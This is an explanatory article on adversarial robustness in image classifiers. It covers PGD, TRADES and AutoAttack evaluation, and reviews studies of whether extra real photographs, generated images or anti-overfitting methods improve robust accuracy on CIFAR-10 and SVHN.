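# Does adversarial robustness in image classifiers need extra or generated data?

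## Adversarial training and what counts as extra data

Adversarial robustness is a model's ability to keep giving correct answers when someone has deliberately altered its input to make it fail. The usual test case is image classifiers, neural networks that assign a picture to one class from a fixed list, because changes a person would hardly notice can make an otherwise accurate classifier mistake a horse for a truck. The main defense is adversarial training, in which the classifier trains on pictures altered to fool it. The most robust classifiers on the standard benchmarks also train on millions of pictures generated by a second neural network. It is not obvious that they need these pictures, because they also tend to be larger and to train for longer, so comparing two published scores usually means comparing several differences at once.

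### Adversarial examples and the perturbation limit

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed just enough to make a classifier label it differently, though a person would still give it the original label. *It Is All About Data*, a survey by Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues (2023) of how training data affect robustness, gives the example of a stop sign that a recognition system mistakes for a speed-limit sign after a small alteration.

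"Slightly" needs a number. A digital colour image is a list of values, three for each pixel (red, green and blue), and each value runs from 0 to 255. The perturbation limit, written ε, is the largest change the attacker may make. On small images it is usually 8/255 in the ℓ∞ distance, which measures the largest change to any single value. In an image of 32 by 32 pixels the attacker may therefore move each of the 3,072 colour values up or down by as much as 8 levels, all of them at once and each by a different amount. That is about 3% of the full range per value. (The ℓ2 distance, which some studies use, is the ordinary straight-line distance over all the values together. It allows a larger change in a few places if the rest stay put.)

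*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) formally defines an adversarial example. Given an image that the classifier gets right, a second image is an adversarial example if its highest-scoring class is wrong, the distance between the two images is at most ε, and all its values are within the permitted range. In the usual setting, called a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the classifier, including its weights. A black-box attacker can only submit images and look at the outputs.

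### Training against the attack

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights, written θ, to make its average loss small. The loss L is a number that is large when the network gives a low probability to the correct label y of an image x; the common choice, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of that probability. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an attacker inside this formula:

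min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner part of the formula is the highest loss that any change δ in the allowed set S can cause for one image x. With the ℓ∞ limit, S contains every δ that changes no colour value by more than ε. E averages this worst-case loss over images and their labels, and the outer part minimises that average over the network's weights. The formula is appealing because it does not depend on any particular attack. If the loss stays low even at the inner maximum, no permitted change can fool the network. However, nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so training relies on an approximation, and the strength of the guarantee depends on how accurate that approximation is.

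The standard approximation is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which climbs towards a higher loss in small steps. One step looks like this:

new x′ = Π( x′ + α · sign(∇L) )

The network first processes the current altered image x′, and a backward pass computes the gradient ∇L, which measures how the loss would respond to a small change in each colour value. (Ordinary training computes the same kind of gradient for the weights.) PGD keeps only the sign of each gradient entry, so every value moves by the same amount α in whichever direction raises the loss. Finally, the projection Π moves any value that is too far from the original image to the nearest permitted level.

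Suppose a colour value in the original photograph is 120 and the limit is 8 levels, so the permitted range is 112 to 128. After a few steps the value is 127 and its gradient is positive. If α is 2 levels, the next step moves it to 129, and the projection returns it to 128. A neighbouring value that also started at 120 is now 115 and has a negative gradient. The step moves it to 113, which the projection leaves unchanged because it is within the range.

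Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, use the now-standard attack settings for small images of ten steps of 2/255 from a random starting point within the limit of 8/255. The steps total 20 levels and the permitted range is 16 levels wide, so a pixel value that starts at one edge can reach the other. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an older attack that needs less computation, takes a single step of the full size ε.

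After the attack, the training algorithm updates the network's weights on the altered image in the usual way. The next attack starts from scratch against the updated network, so a photograph used a hundred times yields a hundred somewhat different training inputs. Repeating the attack also makes adversarial training computationally intensive, since each attack step needs its own forward and backward pass. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that an update with a ten-step attack takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

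### TRADES

Many later methods replace the loss in this scheme with one called TRADES, for a reason that is relevant to extra data. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) divides the images a classifier gets wrong under attack into two kinds: those it gets wrong even when they are unaltered, and those it would otherwise get right but that lie so close to the border between two classes that a permitted change can move them across.

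Reducing one kind of error can increase the other, as their toy example shows. The inputs lie on a line divided into stretches of length ε, whose correct labels alternate between 0 and 1. A classifier that follows the labels exactly makes no mistakes on clean inputs, but an attacker who can move any input by ε can always push it over a border, so the classifier is always wrong under attack. A classifier that answers 1 everywhere is wrong half the time, with or without an attack.

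TRADES gives each kind of error its own term:

L(f(x), y) + β · max over x′ of L(f(x), f(x′))

Here f(x) is the network's output for the clean image and f(x′) its output for an altered version within the limit. The first term is the clean loss used in ordinary training. The second is a consistency term, which is large when the two outputs differ. The weight β balances the two terms, and raising it increases robustness but somewhat reduces accuracy on clean images. Zhang and colleagues, who write the weight as 1/λ, set it to 1 or 6 in their main experiments; Bartoldson and colleagues use 5.

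TRADES also uses PGD to find x′, but first adds a little random noise to x. If the attack started exactly at x, the two outputs would be identical and the consistency term would be at its minimum, so its gradient would be zero and PGD would have no direction to move in.

The correct label y appears only in the first term. The consistency term measures how well two outputs agree, so computing it doesn't require knowing what the picture shows. Zhang and colleagues point out that unlabelled images can therefore help to estimate this second term. In practice, a researcher can also use unlabelled images in the first term by replacing y with a pseudo-label, which is a label that another model assigns.

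### The datasets and the standard test

Most of the evidence on extra data comes from one small dataset, CIFAR-10. Krizhevsky, in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, describes 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. The ten classes are airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck, each with 5,000 training images. Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton made the dataset by labelling a subset of a far larger collection, 80 Million Tiny Images, so researchers who want more unlabelled images of the same sort can look there. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository, CIFAR-10 was originally used in 2009 to evaluate generative models. It is now also used to train them.

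CIFAR-100 comes from the same collection and has 100 classes. ImageNet has far more photographs, and they are larger. Robustness studies commonly use them at 224 by 224 pixels, or about 150,000 colour values per image. The usual perturbation limit for ImageNet is 4/255.

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a classifier labels correctly, and robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly under attack. Measuring robust accuracy exactly would require determining, for every test image, whether any permitted change causes an error, which is computationally infeasible. Researchers instead attack each image and count those the classifier still gets right. An image may pass because no adversarial example exists or because the attack was too weak to find one. The measured figure is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy, and a weak attack overstates it.

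Croce and Hein explain how an ordinary PGD test can go wrong. One cause is the fixed step size, which strongly affects the result and may suit one model but not another. The second, which is harder to notice, is that the cross-entropy loss depends on the scale of the raw scores that a network converts to class probabilities. Multiplying all the scores by a thousand changes none of the classifier's decisions, but the probability of the top class now rounds to 1. The gradient of the loss then becomes zero in computer arithmetic, and PGD makes no progress. The classifier would pass the test without being any more robust.

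AutoAttack is a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning for the model under test. Two are versions of PGD that shorten their steps when progress stalls. One uses cross-entropy, and the other uses a loss built from a ratio of score differences, so multiplying all the scores by the same positive number doesn't change the loss. The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change to the image that flips the decision. The fourth, Square Attack, is a black-box method that uses no gradients, so it still works where gradients are misleading. AutoAttack runs the four in sequence, each on the images that the earlier ones failed to break, and an image counts towards robust accuracy only if all four fail.

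*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) is a public leaderboard built around this test. *VanillaBench* (2026), a newer project that adds ordinary, non-robust models for reference, describes RobustBench as the most widely used standardised benchmark in the field. RobustBench fixes the perturbation limit for each dataset and reruns AutoAttack on submitted models. It excludes some designs that tend to defeat the attack without adding real robustness, such as classifiers with random components. If another attack lowers a model's score further than AutoAttack does, the leaderboard lists that score too.

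The choice of attack affects a model's measured robustness. In an example included with the benchmark software from Croce and colleagues, one model scores 58% on 50 test images under a simple PGD attack and 52% on the same images under two of AutoAttack's four attacks, a difference of three images. During development, some studies use a test that takes less compute and keep AutoAttack for the final figures. Bartoldson and colleagues fit their scaling curves to accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack, which they say tends to be about one percentage point higher than accuracy under AutoAttack. New methods often win by a point or less, so figures from the two tests are not directly comparable.

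### Where the training images come from

Adversarial training counts as using no extra data when it draws only on the original training set, which for CIFAR-10 is 50,000 labelled photographs. Cropping, mirroring or blending these photographs does not count as adding data, because every input still comes directly from the original set.

Extra real data means photographs from outside the benchmark's training set, with or without labels. They add new information about the world, such as cats in poses or against backgrounds that appear in none of the 5,000 training photographs of cats.

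Generated data are images sampled from a generative model. Recent ones mostly come from diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images and can then turn pure noise into a new picture step by step. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, note that the leading recipe of this type trains its diffusion model without any additional real data. A million generated pictures of cats would then all derive from the same 5,000 photographs, though the classifier may well learn something from them that it would not have learned from the photographs directly. Whether to call this "extra data" is partly a matter of taste, and RobustBench does not mark generated images in its extra-data column.

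Data-free distillation trains a new network without the original training images, which may be private or lost. The new network, called the student, learns to reproduce the outputs of an existing robust classifier, called the teacher, on artificial images.

Papers use "data-free" both for this method, which uses none of the 50,000 original photographs, and for training on all of them and nothing else. The table gives the two methods separate names.

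| Name | What the classifier trains on | Real images behind it |
|---|---|---|
| No-extra-data training | The original training set | The original training set |
| Training with extra real data | The original set and outside photographs | The original set and outside photographs |
| Training with generated data | Generated images, usually with the original set | The original set, if the generator trained on nothing else |
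| Data-free distillation | Artificial images only | The teacher's training images |

### What a comparison can hold equal

Pool size is the number of distinct images available for training. The number of image presentations is how many times the network trains on any image, counting repeats. An epoch is one pass through the whole pool, so 100 epochs on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images are 5 million presentations. To measure the value of each additional distinct image, Bartoldson and colleagues generated enough images to use almost every one just once. Their pools of 5 to 100 million images correspond to the presentations in 100 to 2,000 ordinary CIFAR-10 epochs.

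Some papers count training steps instead, where one step is one update of the weights on a batch of images. The number of steps is proportional to the number of presentations only if the batch size stays the same. With batches of 1,024, 20 million presentations take about 19,500 steps, and doubling the batch size halves the number of steps.

Neither count measures how much computation a presentation takes, which depends on the size of the classifier. Most classifiers in this literature are WideResNets, named by their depth and width factor, so WRN-28-10 has depth 28 and width factor 10. Those trained by Bartoldson and colleagues range from 6 million to 316 million weights. Total compute accounts for these differences. It includes the compute used to train the classifier, attacks included, and to train the generator, sample its images and filter out the bad ones. Sampling adds to the total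 because a diffusion model has to run its network at least once for every denoising step of every image.

Suppose method A trains on the 50,000 original images for 400 epochs, and method B trains the same network on 1 million generated images for 20 epochs. Both come to 20 million image presentations, so if the batch size and the attack are the same, the two classifiers take the same compute to train. The comparison is fair by that measure, but B's pool of images is twenty times as large. B also uses compute to generate its images. If each presentation takes one unit of compute, training the generator takes 5 million units, and sampling takes 3 units per image, then B's total is 28 million units against A's 20 million.

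A could train for 560 epochs instead of 400 to match B's total. This may not help, because a classifier that trains repeatedly on a small pool of images can lose robust accuracy on test images even as it gains on the training images, a problem called robust overfitting. It is also debatable whether B's total should include the generator. Huang and colleagues train on 1, 20 or 50 million CIFAR-10 images that another group had already generated and released, so they only had to download them. Someone with a new dataset and no generator would have to train one and generate the images, so the total should include both.

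The last quantity is the number of real images that any model involved has trained on, including images the classifier itself never trained on. In the invented example it is 50,000 for both methods, provided that B's generator trained only on the original set. If the generator had trained on photographs from across the web, B would be using extra real data indirectly, and neither pool size nor presentations would show it. Pretrained weights raise the same problem. For ImageNet, Huang and colleagues start their classifiers from DINOv3, a vision model already trained on a large collection of other photographs. The problem can also arise in data-free distillation, because a student whose own pool contains no original images may have a teacher that trained on all 50,000.

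## The argument that robustness needs more data, and the test with 500,000 unlabelled photographs

Ordinary training on CIFAR-10's 50,000 photographs produces classifiers that label about 96% of new images correctly. Classifiers trained adversarially on the same photographs are much less accurate under attack. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) trained a wide residual network that withstood a PGD attack on nearly all of its training images but on only 47% of the test images. Without an attack, it labelled about 87% of the test images correctly. The network was evidently large enough, and its training good enough, to make it robust on the training images. That robustness did not carry over to new images, which usually means that a model has had too few examples to learn from.

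Schmidt and colleagues therefore compared how many training examples a classifier needs for robust accuracy and for ordinary accuracy. They began with an artificial problem simple enough to analyse on paper.

### The Gaussian model

Each input in this problem is a list of d numbers and belongs to one of two classes, +1 or −1, with equal probability. A fixed list θ*, which the learner does not know, is the average input of class +1, and its negative is the average input of class −1. An actual input differs from its class average by random noise:

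x = y · θ* + σ · g

Here y is the class, g is a list of d independent draws from the standard normal distribution, and σ sets the size of the noise. The length of θ* is √d, so its entries have a typical size of 1. The noise may be far larger, up to a small constant times the fourth root of d. A single entry of the input then reveals almost nothing about the class, but many entries together can identify it reliably.

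A very simple learner can classify accurately after seeing one labelled example. It multiplies the example by its label to get a list of weights, w = yx. To classify a new input, it multiplies each entry by the matching weight, adds up the products and predicts the sign of the sum. Schmidt and colleagues prove that, with high probability, this rule misclassifies at most 1% of new inputs if σ is at most about d^(1/4)/10.7.

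The constants in the proofs are conservative, so a direct calculation gives a better idea of the sizes involved. Let d be 100 million, let every entry of θ* be +1 or −1, and let σ be 50, which is half the fourth root of d. For a new input of class +1, each of the 100 million products adds 1 to the sum on average, so the sum averages 100 million. Noise gives it a standard deviation of about 25 million. The answer is wrong only if the sum falls at least four standard deviations below its average, which happens for about one in 30,000 inputs.

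### What the attacker changes

An attacker who can move every entry of the new input by up to ε = 1/4 does the most damage by moving each entry against the sign of its weight. This lowers the sum by ε times the total size of the weights. That total is large because weights learned from a single example are mostly noise. Their average size is about 40, although the signal in each is only 1. The attack therefore subtracts about 10 in each of the 100 million places where the signal adds 1. The sum falls from an average of 100 million to about minus 900 million, so practically every input is misclassified.

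More examples help because the learner can average them. Averaging n examples shrinks the noise in each weight to σ/√n and leaves the signal at 1. As long as the noise still dominates, the average size of a weight is about 0.8σ/√n, and the attack stops working once ε times this size falls below 1. That happens when

n > 0.64 · ε²σ²

Since σ is proportional to the fourth root of d, σ² is proportional to the square root of d, and so is n when ε is fixed. In this case, the formula gives an n of about 100, whereas one training example was enough without an attacker. A more careful calculation puts the turning point slightly higher. With 100 training examples, three-quarters of inputs are still misclassified under attack, and with 117, fewer than 1% are.

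Schmidt and colleagues prove a guarantee and a limit. The guarantee applies to the averaging rule when σ is at most d^(1/4)/32. For ε between d^(−1/4)/4 and 1/4, the rule has a robust error of at most 1%, with high probability, if n is at least 64ε²√d. For smaller ε, one example is enough to achieve this.

The limit covers every possible learning algorithm, including neural networks with unlimited computing power. It assumes that the entries of θ* are themselves random draws from a standard normal distribution. If

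n ≤ ε²σ² / (8 · ln d)

then the expected robust error of any algorithm is at least (1 − 1/d)/2, which is practically a coin toss. The proof turns on what a learner can still not know after n examples. Given those examples, the next input of class +1 comes from a Gaussian cloud whose centre is a shrunken version of their average, and the next input of class −1 comes from its mirror image. If no entry of that centre is larger than ε, the attacker can subtract the centre from every positive input and add it to every negative one. The two clouds then coincide, and no classifier can tell them apart.

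With σ proportional to the fourth root of d, the guarantee and the limit differ only by constants and a factor of ln d, but the constants are large. For the noise and attack in the worked example, the limit is 1.06 examples, which rules out learning from one example but not from two. For CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 colour values, choosing σ and ε in the same way gives a limit of about a hundredth of an example, which rules out nothing. The theorem is good evidence of how the number of examples needed grows with dimension, but it doesn't provide an estimate of how many photographs a classifier needs.

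### A model in which the gap disappears

The same paper contains a second artificial problem, the Bernoulli model, in which every entry is either +1 or −1. Each entry equals y times the matching entry of θ* with probability 1/2 + τ, and otherwise has the opposite sign. One training example is again enough for ordinary accuracy, even when the bias τ is as small as a constant times d^(−1/4).

An attacker makes this problem hard too for linear classifiers, which answer with the sign of a weighted sum. If ε is of the same order as τ, the number of examples they need grows as √d, apart from a logarithmic factor. If ε is more than 3τ, every linear classifier misclassifies at least a sixth of inputs under attack, however many examples it learns from.

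A small non-linear step solves the problem if the learner rounds each entry to +1 when it is zero or more and to −1 otherwise before classifying. A change smaller than 1 cannot move an entry across zero, so rounding restores the original input exactly, and one example is enough for any ε below 1. The Gaussian and Bernoulli problems are about equally easy without an attacker, but under attack the numbers of examples they require differ by a factor of about √d. The amount of extra data needed for robustness therefore depends on the data's distribution and on whether the classifier includes an operation suited to it.

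Schmidt and colleagues looked for both effects in real images. They trained networks on nested subsets of CIFAR-10, MNIST (handwritten digits) and SVHN (more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers). They attacked the networks with 20 steps of PGD and kept the best result for each subset size over several network sizes and training limits. On all three datasets, reaching a given accuracy took far more training images under attack than without one. SVHN was large enough for ordinary accuracy to stop rising, which happened well before robust accuracy reached its maximum.

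Almost every pixel in an MNIST image is close to black or white, like the inputs of the Bernoulli model. When Schmidt and colleagues replaced the network's first layer with a fixed thresholding layer, it needed considerably fewer training images to reach good robust accuracy. The same change made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, whose colour values are not close to two extremes.

### From the theorem to photographs

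Photographs of cats and trucks do not form two round clouds, and Schmidt and colleagues discuss why the theorem might not apply to real images. The noise in real images could be much smaller than the model assumes. Or an algorithm could work for the particular θ* of real images while failing for most others, because its designers built in some knowledge of what images are like. Convolutional layers already do this to a degree by applying the same small filter across the picture. If such an algorithm is possible, better-designed training could partly replace extra images. The experiments with subsets do not rule this out, since they measured what the methods of 2018 achieved with each number of images.

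Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, described the Gaussian model as the only known formal example of such a gap in the number of examples needed. They also cited theoretical models in which the obstacle may be computation instead of data, and others in which robust and ordinary accuracy conflict. In the toy example from Zhang and colleagues, where labels alternate along a line, even a learner that knew every label could not be both accurate and robust, so more data would not help. Theory alone cannot settle which description fits CIFAR-10, but an experiment that adds photographs can at least show whether they help.

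### Why the added examples need no labels

Labelled photographs are expensive, and CIFAR-10 has no spare ones. In 2019, several groups independently noticed that the extra examples don't need labels. Among them, Carmon and colleagues proved this for the Gaussian model and tested it by adding new photographs to CIFAR-10. Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues did the same in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019).

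In the worked example above, the rule learned from one labelled input was useless under attack but almost perfect on unaltered inputs, so it can label more of them. If the learner uses this rule to label 117 unlabelled examples, then averages them using these pseudo-labels, the resulting robust classifier is practically the same as one learned from 117 true labels.

The pseudo-labels can be much worse than this. Suppose a third of them are wrong. The wrong third cancels an equal third of the right ones, so the signal in the average is only a third as strong, but it still points in the right direction. Noise continues to shrink as the number of examples grows, and only the direction of the weights matters to a classifier that answers with a sign. Carmon and colleagues prove this for a slightly more general version of the model, where a first classifier needs n₀ labels to reach an ordinary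 error of at most a third. A robust error of at most 0.1% then takes

4 · n₀ · ε² · √(d/n₀) labelled examples

or n₀ labelled examples plus 72 times that many unlabelled ones. These are quantities that suffice according to the proofs, and the real ones may be smaller. The factor of 72 does not grow with d, so the part of the requirement that grows with dimension needs no labels. Uesato and colleagues prove a similar result with a single labelled example and a number of unlabelled ones proportional to ε²√d.

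Irrelevant examples are a greater problem. If only a fraction α of the unlabelled inputs belongs to either class and the rest is pure noise, the learner needs 1/α² times as many unlabelled inputs in total. If half are irrelevant, for example, it needs four times as many.

### Choosing half a million photographs

Carmon and colleagues turned this argument into robust self-training, a method for neural networks. They took the unlabelled images from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection from which CIFAR-10 was drawn. Its makers had collected 79,302,017 colour pictures by entering keywords into image search engines, then shrunk them to 32 by 32 pixels. Most of the pictures show none of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, and the keywords are unreliable labels.

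To find the relevant ones, Carmon and colleagues trained a WRN-28-10 to recognise eleven classes. Ten were those of CIFAR-10, and the eleventh was a catch-all made from a million random pictures whose keywords do not occur in CIFAR-10. The finished network could tell CIFAR-10 images from other pictures 93.8% of the time. (The group used CIFAR-10's test images when deciding at which point to stop training this network, a small departure from strict separation of training and test data.)

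The collection also contains CIFAR-10's test images, and training on them would inflate a classifier's score. Carmon and colleagues removed every picture within an ℓ2 distance of 2000/255 of any test image, with colour values on a scale from 0 to 1. Spread evenly over an image, this distance is a difference of about 36 of the 255 levels in each colour value, so the filter also removed many pictures that were only similar to a test image, leaving 65,807,640 pictures.

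For each of the ten classes, they then took the 50,000 remaining pictures that the selection network assigned to that class with the greatest confidence. The resulting set is ten times as large as the CIFAR-10 training set, but many of the pictures selected as frogs and deer show something else. The group estimates that 90 to 95% of the whole set is relevant.

They then labelled these 500,000 pictures with a second WRN-28-10, trained in the ordinary way on CIFAR-10 alone. It classified 96.0% of test images correctly. It was not robust, but it didn't have to be, because it only labelled unaltered pictures.

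Finally, they trained a third WRN-28-10 from scratch with the TRADES loss on all 550,000 images, treating the pseudo-labels as correct. Each batch contained 128 original images and 128 added ones. Training took 39,000 steps, or about 10 million image presentations, made up of 100 passes through CIFAR-10 and 10 through the added pictures. Each added picture therefore had a tenth of the influence of an original one. The selection network had also trained on a million other real photographs, so the total behind the result is closer to 1.5 million.

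### What the photographs added

The strongest attack in the main comparison was a PGD attack with 40 steps and five random restarts, which Carmon and colleagues had tuned against their own model. At a perturbation limit of 8/255, the new classifier labelled 62.5% of test images correctly under this attack. The published TRADES model, with a slightly larger network and no added images, scored 55.4%. Increasing the restarts to twenty lowered the new classifier's accuracy only to 62.3%. On unperturbed images, the new classifier scored 89.7%, compared with 84.9% for the TRADES model.

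The added images did not produce robustness by themselves. When the last step used ordinary training with the same 500,000 images, clean accuracy was 96.4% and robust accuracy was zero.

Part of the improvement came from avoiding robust overfitting. When Carmon and colleagues ran their own training settings without the added images, robust accuracy fell towards the end and finished at 50.8%. They then switched to the original TRADES settings and kept the best intermediate version of the network, which reached 54.1%. This is the fairest baseline for their result, since it uses the same WRN-28-10, and the gain over it is about eight points. Against the network that overfitted, the same photographs would appear to add nearly twelve. A better remedy for overfitting might recover some of the eight points without any new pictures.

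SVHN allowed a cleaner comparison. It has a core training set of about 73,000 images and an extra set of about 531,000 easier ones, all with true labels, so Carmon and colleagues could remove labels to measure how much they helped. The team trained a WRN-16-8 in three ways, each with 98,000 steps and the same batch size, at a perturbation limit of 4/255.

| Training images for SVHN | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD) |
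|---|---|---|
| 73,000 labelled | 94.7% | 75.3% |
| 73,000 labelled and 531,000 with pseudo-labels | 97.1% | 86.0% |
| 604,000 labelled | 97.5% | 86.4% |

All three cases used the same number of image presentations, so the gain of more than ten points came from the larger pool, not longer training. True labels added only 0.4 points. But the baseline went through its small pool about 170 times, so overfitting may again explain some of its deficit.

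Attacks can miss adversarial examples, so Carmon and colleagues also measured certified accuracy, the share of images proven to be classified correctly after any change within the limit. They trained networks on images with random noise, then had each network classify thousands of noisy copies of a test image and took the most common class as its prediction. A large enough majority guarantees, up to a small statistical error, that no change below a certain size can alter the prediction. At a limit of 2/255, the added photographs raised certified accuracy from 58.6% to 63.8%. Training the baseline for longer did not improve its certified accuracy. A weak attack cannot explain this gain from the added photographs, though it was measured at a much smaller limit than 8/255.

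### How many pictures, and how good?

A random 100,000 of the 500,000 photographs gave about half of the full gain, so the number of photographs mattered less than the tenfold increase might suggest. With only 40,000, the result was worse than the TRADES baseline, probably because Carmon and colleagues had not adjusted the training settings for so few. For the same reason, they warn against reading a trend into these figures.

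The relevance of the pictures mattered more. In tests with a smaller network, they replaced some or all of the selected pictures with random ones from the same collection, keeping the total at 500,000. Robust accuracy with 80% selected pictures was close to that with the full selected set, and 50% still gave a noticeable gain. Random pictures alone gave practically no gain.

*Explaining Adversarial Vulnerability with a Data Sparsity Hypothesis* (2021) later found, however, that unlabelled data generated from Gaussian noise gave only slightly lower robust accuracy than pictures from 80 Million Tiny Images. That experiment was much smaller, with at most 512 labelled images per class and one unlabelled image for each labelled one. It also used a different training method and relied on FGSM and PGD attacks, which can overstate robustness. The result is a reason to check whether added photographs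 help because of what they show, but it is weak evidence against the larger experiment.

Errors in the pseudo-labels did little harm. Uesato and colleagues gave some of their unlabelled images deliberately wrong labels and found that robust accuracy hardly changed until more than about a fifth of the labels were wrong. With nearly half wrong, robust accuracy was still 8 points higher than with the best method that used no unlabelled images. They argue that the added images mainly teach the network to give the same answer to an image and its altered versions, and that correct labels matter less for this. In another test, they kept the labels of only 4,000 CIFAR-10 images. Adding 32,000 unlabelled images raised accuracy under a 20-step attack from 32.5% to 54.1%, compared with 55.5% when those 32,000 had their true labels.

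### The same photographs under stronger attacks

Uesato and colleagues also added pictures from 80 Million Tiny Images to the full CIFAR-10 training set, but selected them differently. They kept only pictures whose search keywords matched the ten classes, removed near-copies of test images, and ranked the rest by the confidence of an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier. They tested the resulting models with a 20-step attack and with MultiTargeted, a much stronger attack that targets each wrong class separately.

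| Added photographs | Network depth | Clean accuracy | 20-step attack | MultiTargeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (TRADES) | 34 | 84.9% | 57.1% | 52.6% |
| 100,000 | 34 | 86.0% | 59.4% | 52.6% |
| 200,000 | 34 | 85.9% | 62.2% | 53.4% |
| 500,000 | 34 | 78.3% | 58.0% | 49.0% |
| 200,000 | 70 | 86.8% | 62.9% | 55.0% |
| 200,000 | 106 | 86.5% | 63.7% | 56.3% |

The headline improvement was from 52.6% to 56.3%, but the better model was also three times as deep. At the same depth, adding 200,000 photographs improved accuracy by 5 points under the weaker attack and only 0.8 under the stronger one. The networks trained with the photographs were at a slight disadvantage in this comparison, because they had a width factor of 8 and the TRADES network had 10. Uesato and colleagues moved to deeper networks because the smaller ones could no longer fit the enlarged training set under attack. Larger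 networks may benefit more from added data for this reason, but Uesato and colleagues did not train a network of depth 106 on CIFAR-10 alone, so the table doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the photographs and how much from the added depth.

Increasing the number of pictures from 200,000 to 500,000 lowered robust accuracy by more than 4 points. Uesato and colleagues attribute the drop to the larger share of irrelevant pictures further down the ranking. Carmon and colleagues also used 500,000 pictures from the same collection but got good results, perhaps because their selection network had a class for pictures that did not belong. The two groups also used different losses and batch sizes, so selection may not fully explain the difference.

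AutoAttack appeared a year later and made the released models comparable under the same attack. The classifier from Carmon and colleagues scores about 59.5%, the deepest one from Uesato and colleagues about 56%, and the TRADES model about 53%. The gain from robust self-training is about 6.5 points, slightly less than the 7 points under PGD, so most of the gain was real. However, the small gain at depth 34 shows that photographs from the same source could also help very little.

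### The loss of the source

Researchers could not simply add more pictures from 80 Million Tiny Images. Carmon and colleagues had found that the dataset contained few relevant images beyond the 500,000 they had taken, and that taking more would lower the quality.

In 2020, the collection's makers withdrew it after outside researchers drew attention to slurs among its labels and to offensive images. The pictures and labels had been gathered automatically, and nobody had checked them. The makers said the collection was too large, and its pictures too small, for people to inspect reliably, and they asked others to stop using it and delete their copies. Anyone who complied could no longer repeat these experiments exactly or draw a new selection from the collection. Images from a generator trained on CIFAR-10's own 50,000 photographs were an attractive substitute because they required no outside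 collection, and researchers could produce as many as their computing resources allowed.

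## Training on the original 50,000 images alone

The photographs from 80 Million Tiny Images helped CIFAR-10 classifiers partly by protecting them against robust overfitting. The value of extra data therefore depends on how well researchers can prevent overfitting without it, and on how much more robustness they can gain from the original 50,000 photographs in other ways.

### Robust overfitting

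In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues and tracked the classifier's robust accuracy through training. They cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, after 100 epochs and again after 150. Shortly after the first cut, robust accuracy on the test images rose to 56.8% under a ten-step PGD attack. It then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, even as accuracy on the training images kept improving.

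Ordinary training rarely has this problem. Test accuracy usually keeps rising slowly even after a network has memorised its training images, so most practitioners train for as long as they can. In adversarial training, doing so lowered robust accuracy by 8 points on CIFAR-10, nearly 7 on SVHN and CIFAR-100, and more than 20 on ImageNet. TRADES and single-step FGSM training overfit too.

The simplest remedy is early stopping: saving the network at intervals during training and keeping the best version. With only this change, the original form of adversarial training reached 57.7% accuracy under the 20-step attack that Zhang and colleagues had used to test TRADES. The published TRADES score was 56.6%, also from a version saved early. When Rice and colleagues ran the TRADES code to the end, robust accuracy fell from 55.9% to 49.4%. They concluded that early stopping could match almost all the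 gains that newer algorithms had claimed over the original.

Choosing the best version of a network by its score on the test images would leak information about those images, so Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 training images for the choice. With a ResNet-18, a smaller network than the usual WideResNets, the version chosen this way scored 53.1% on the test images. The best version of the whole run scored 53.3%, only 0.2 percentage points higher.

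They also looked for a way to train to the end without the decline. Lowering the learning rate more gradually gave a lower peak and the same decline afterwards. Wider networks were more robust but also overfitted. A penalty on large weights, a standard remedy for overfitting in ordinary training, did not help much either.

Data augmentation was more promising because it makes the training images more varied. Adversarial training already used random crops and mirror images. Rice and colleagues tried two stronger methods: Cutout, which blanks out a square of the image, and MixUp, which blends two whole images and their labels. They also tried the 500,000 photographs that Carmon and colleagues had selected.

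| Remedy (ResNet-18, CIFAR-10) | Best robust accuracy during training | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on large weights | 53.6% | 44.8% |
| Cutout | 53.3% | 51.2% |
| MixUp | 53.7% | 50.9% |
| 500,000 added photographs | 59.8% | 52.9% |

Cutout and MixUp made the decline smaller, but their best scores were within half a point of the 53.3% from ordinary cropping. Only the photographs raised the peak substantially, by 6.5 points. Early stopping could be used with or without the photographs, so the gain does not come only from reducing overfitting. It may be somewhat overstated, though, because robust accuracy with the photographs varied by about four points between late epochs, and choosing the best epoch on the test images favours scores that vary this much.

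### Augmentation with weight averaging

Two other groups also tried stronger augmentation and found no benefit. Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, then showed that it does help in combination with weight averaging. This technique keeps a second copy of the network next to the one in training. After every update, each weight θ′ in the copy moves slightly towards the current weight θ:

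new θ′ = τ · θ′ + (1 − τ) · θ

The training attack and the updates use only θ, and the averaged copy is the final classifier. Rebuffi and colleagues set τ to 0.999, so the copy mostly reflects the last thousand or so updates, or about ten epochs with their batches of 512 images.

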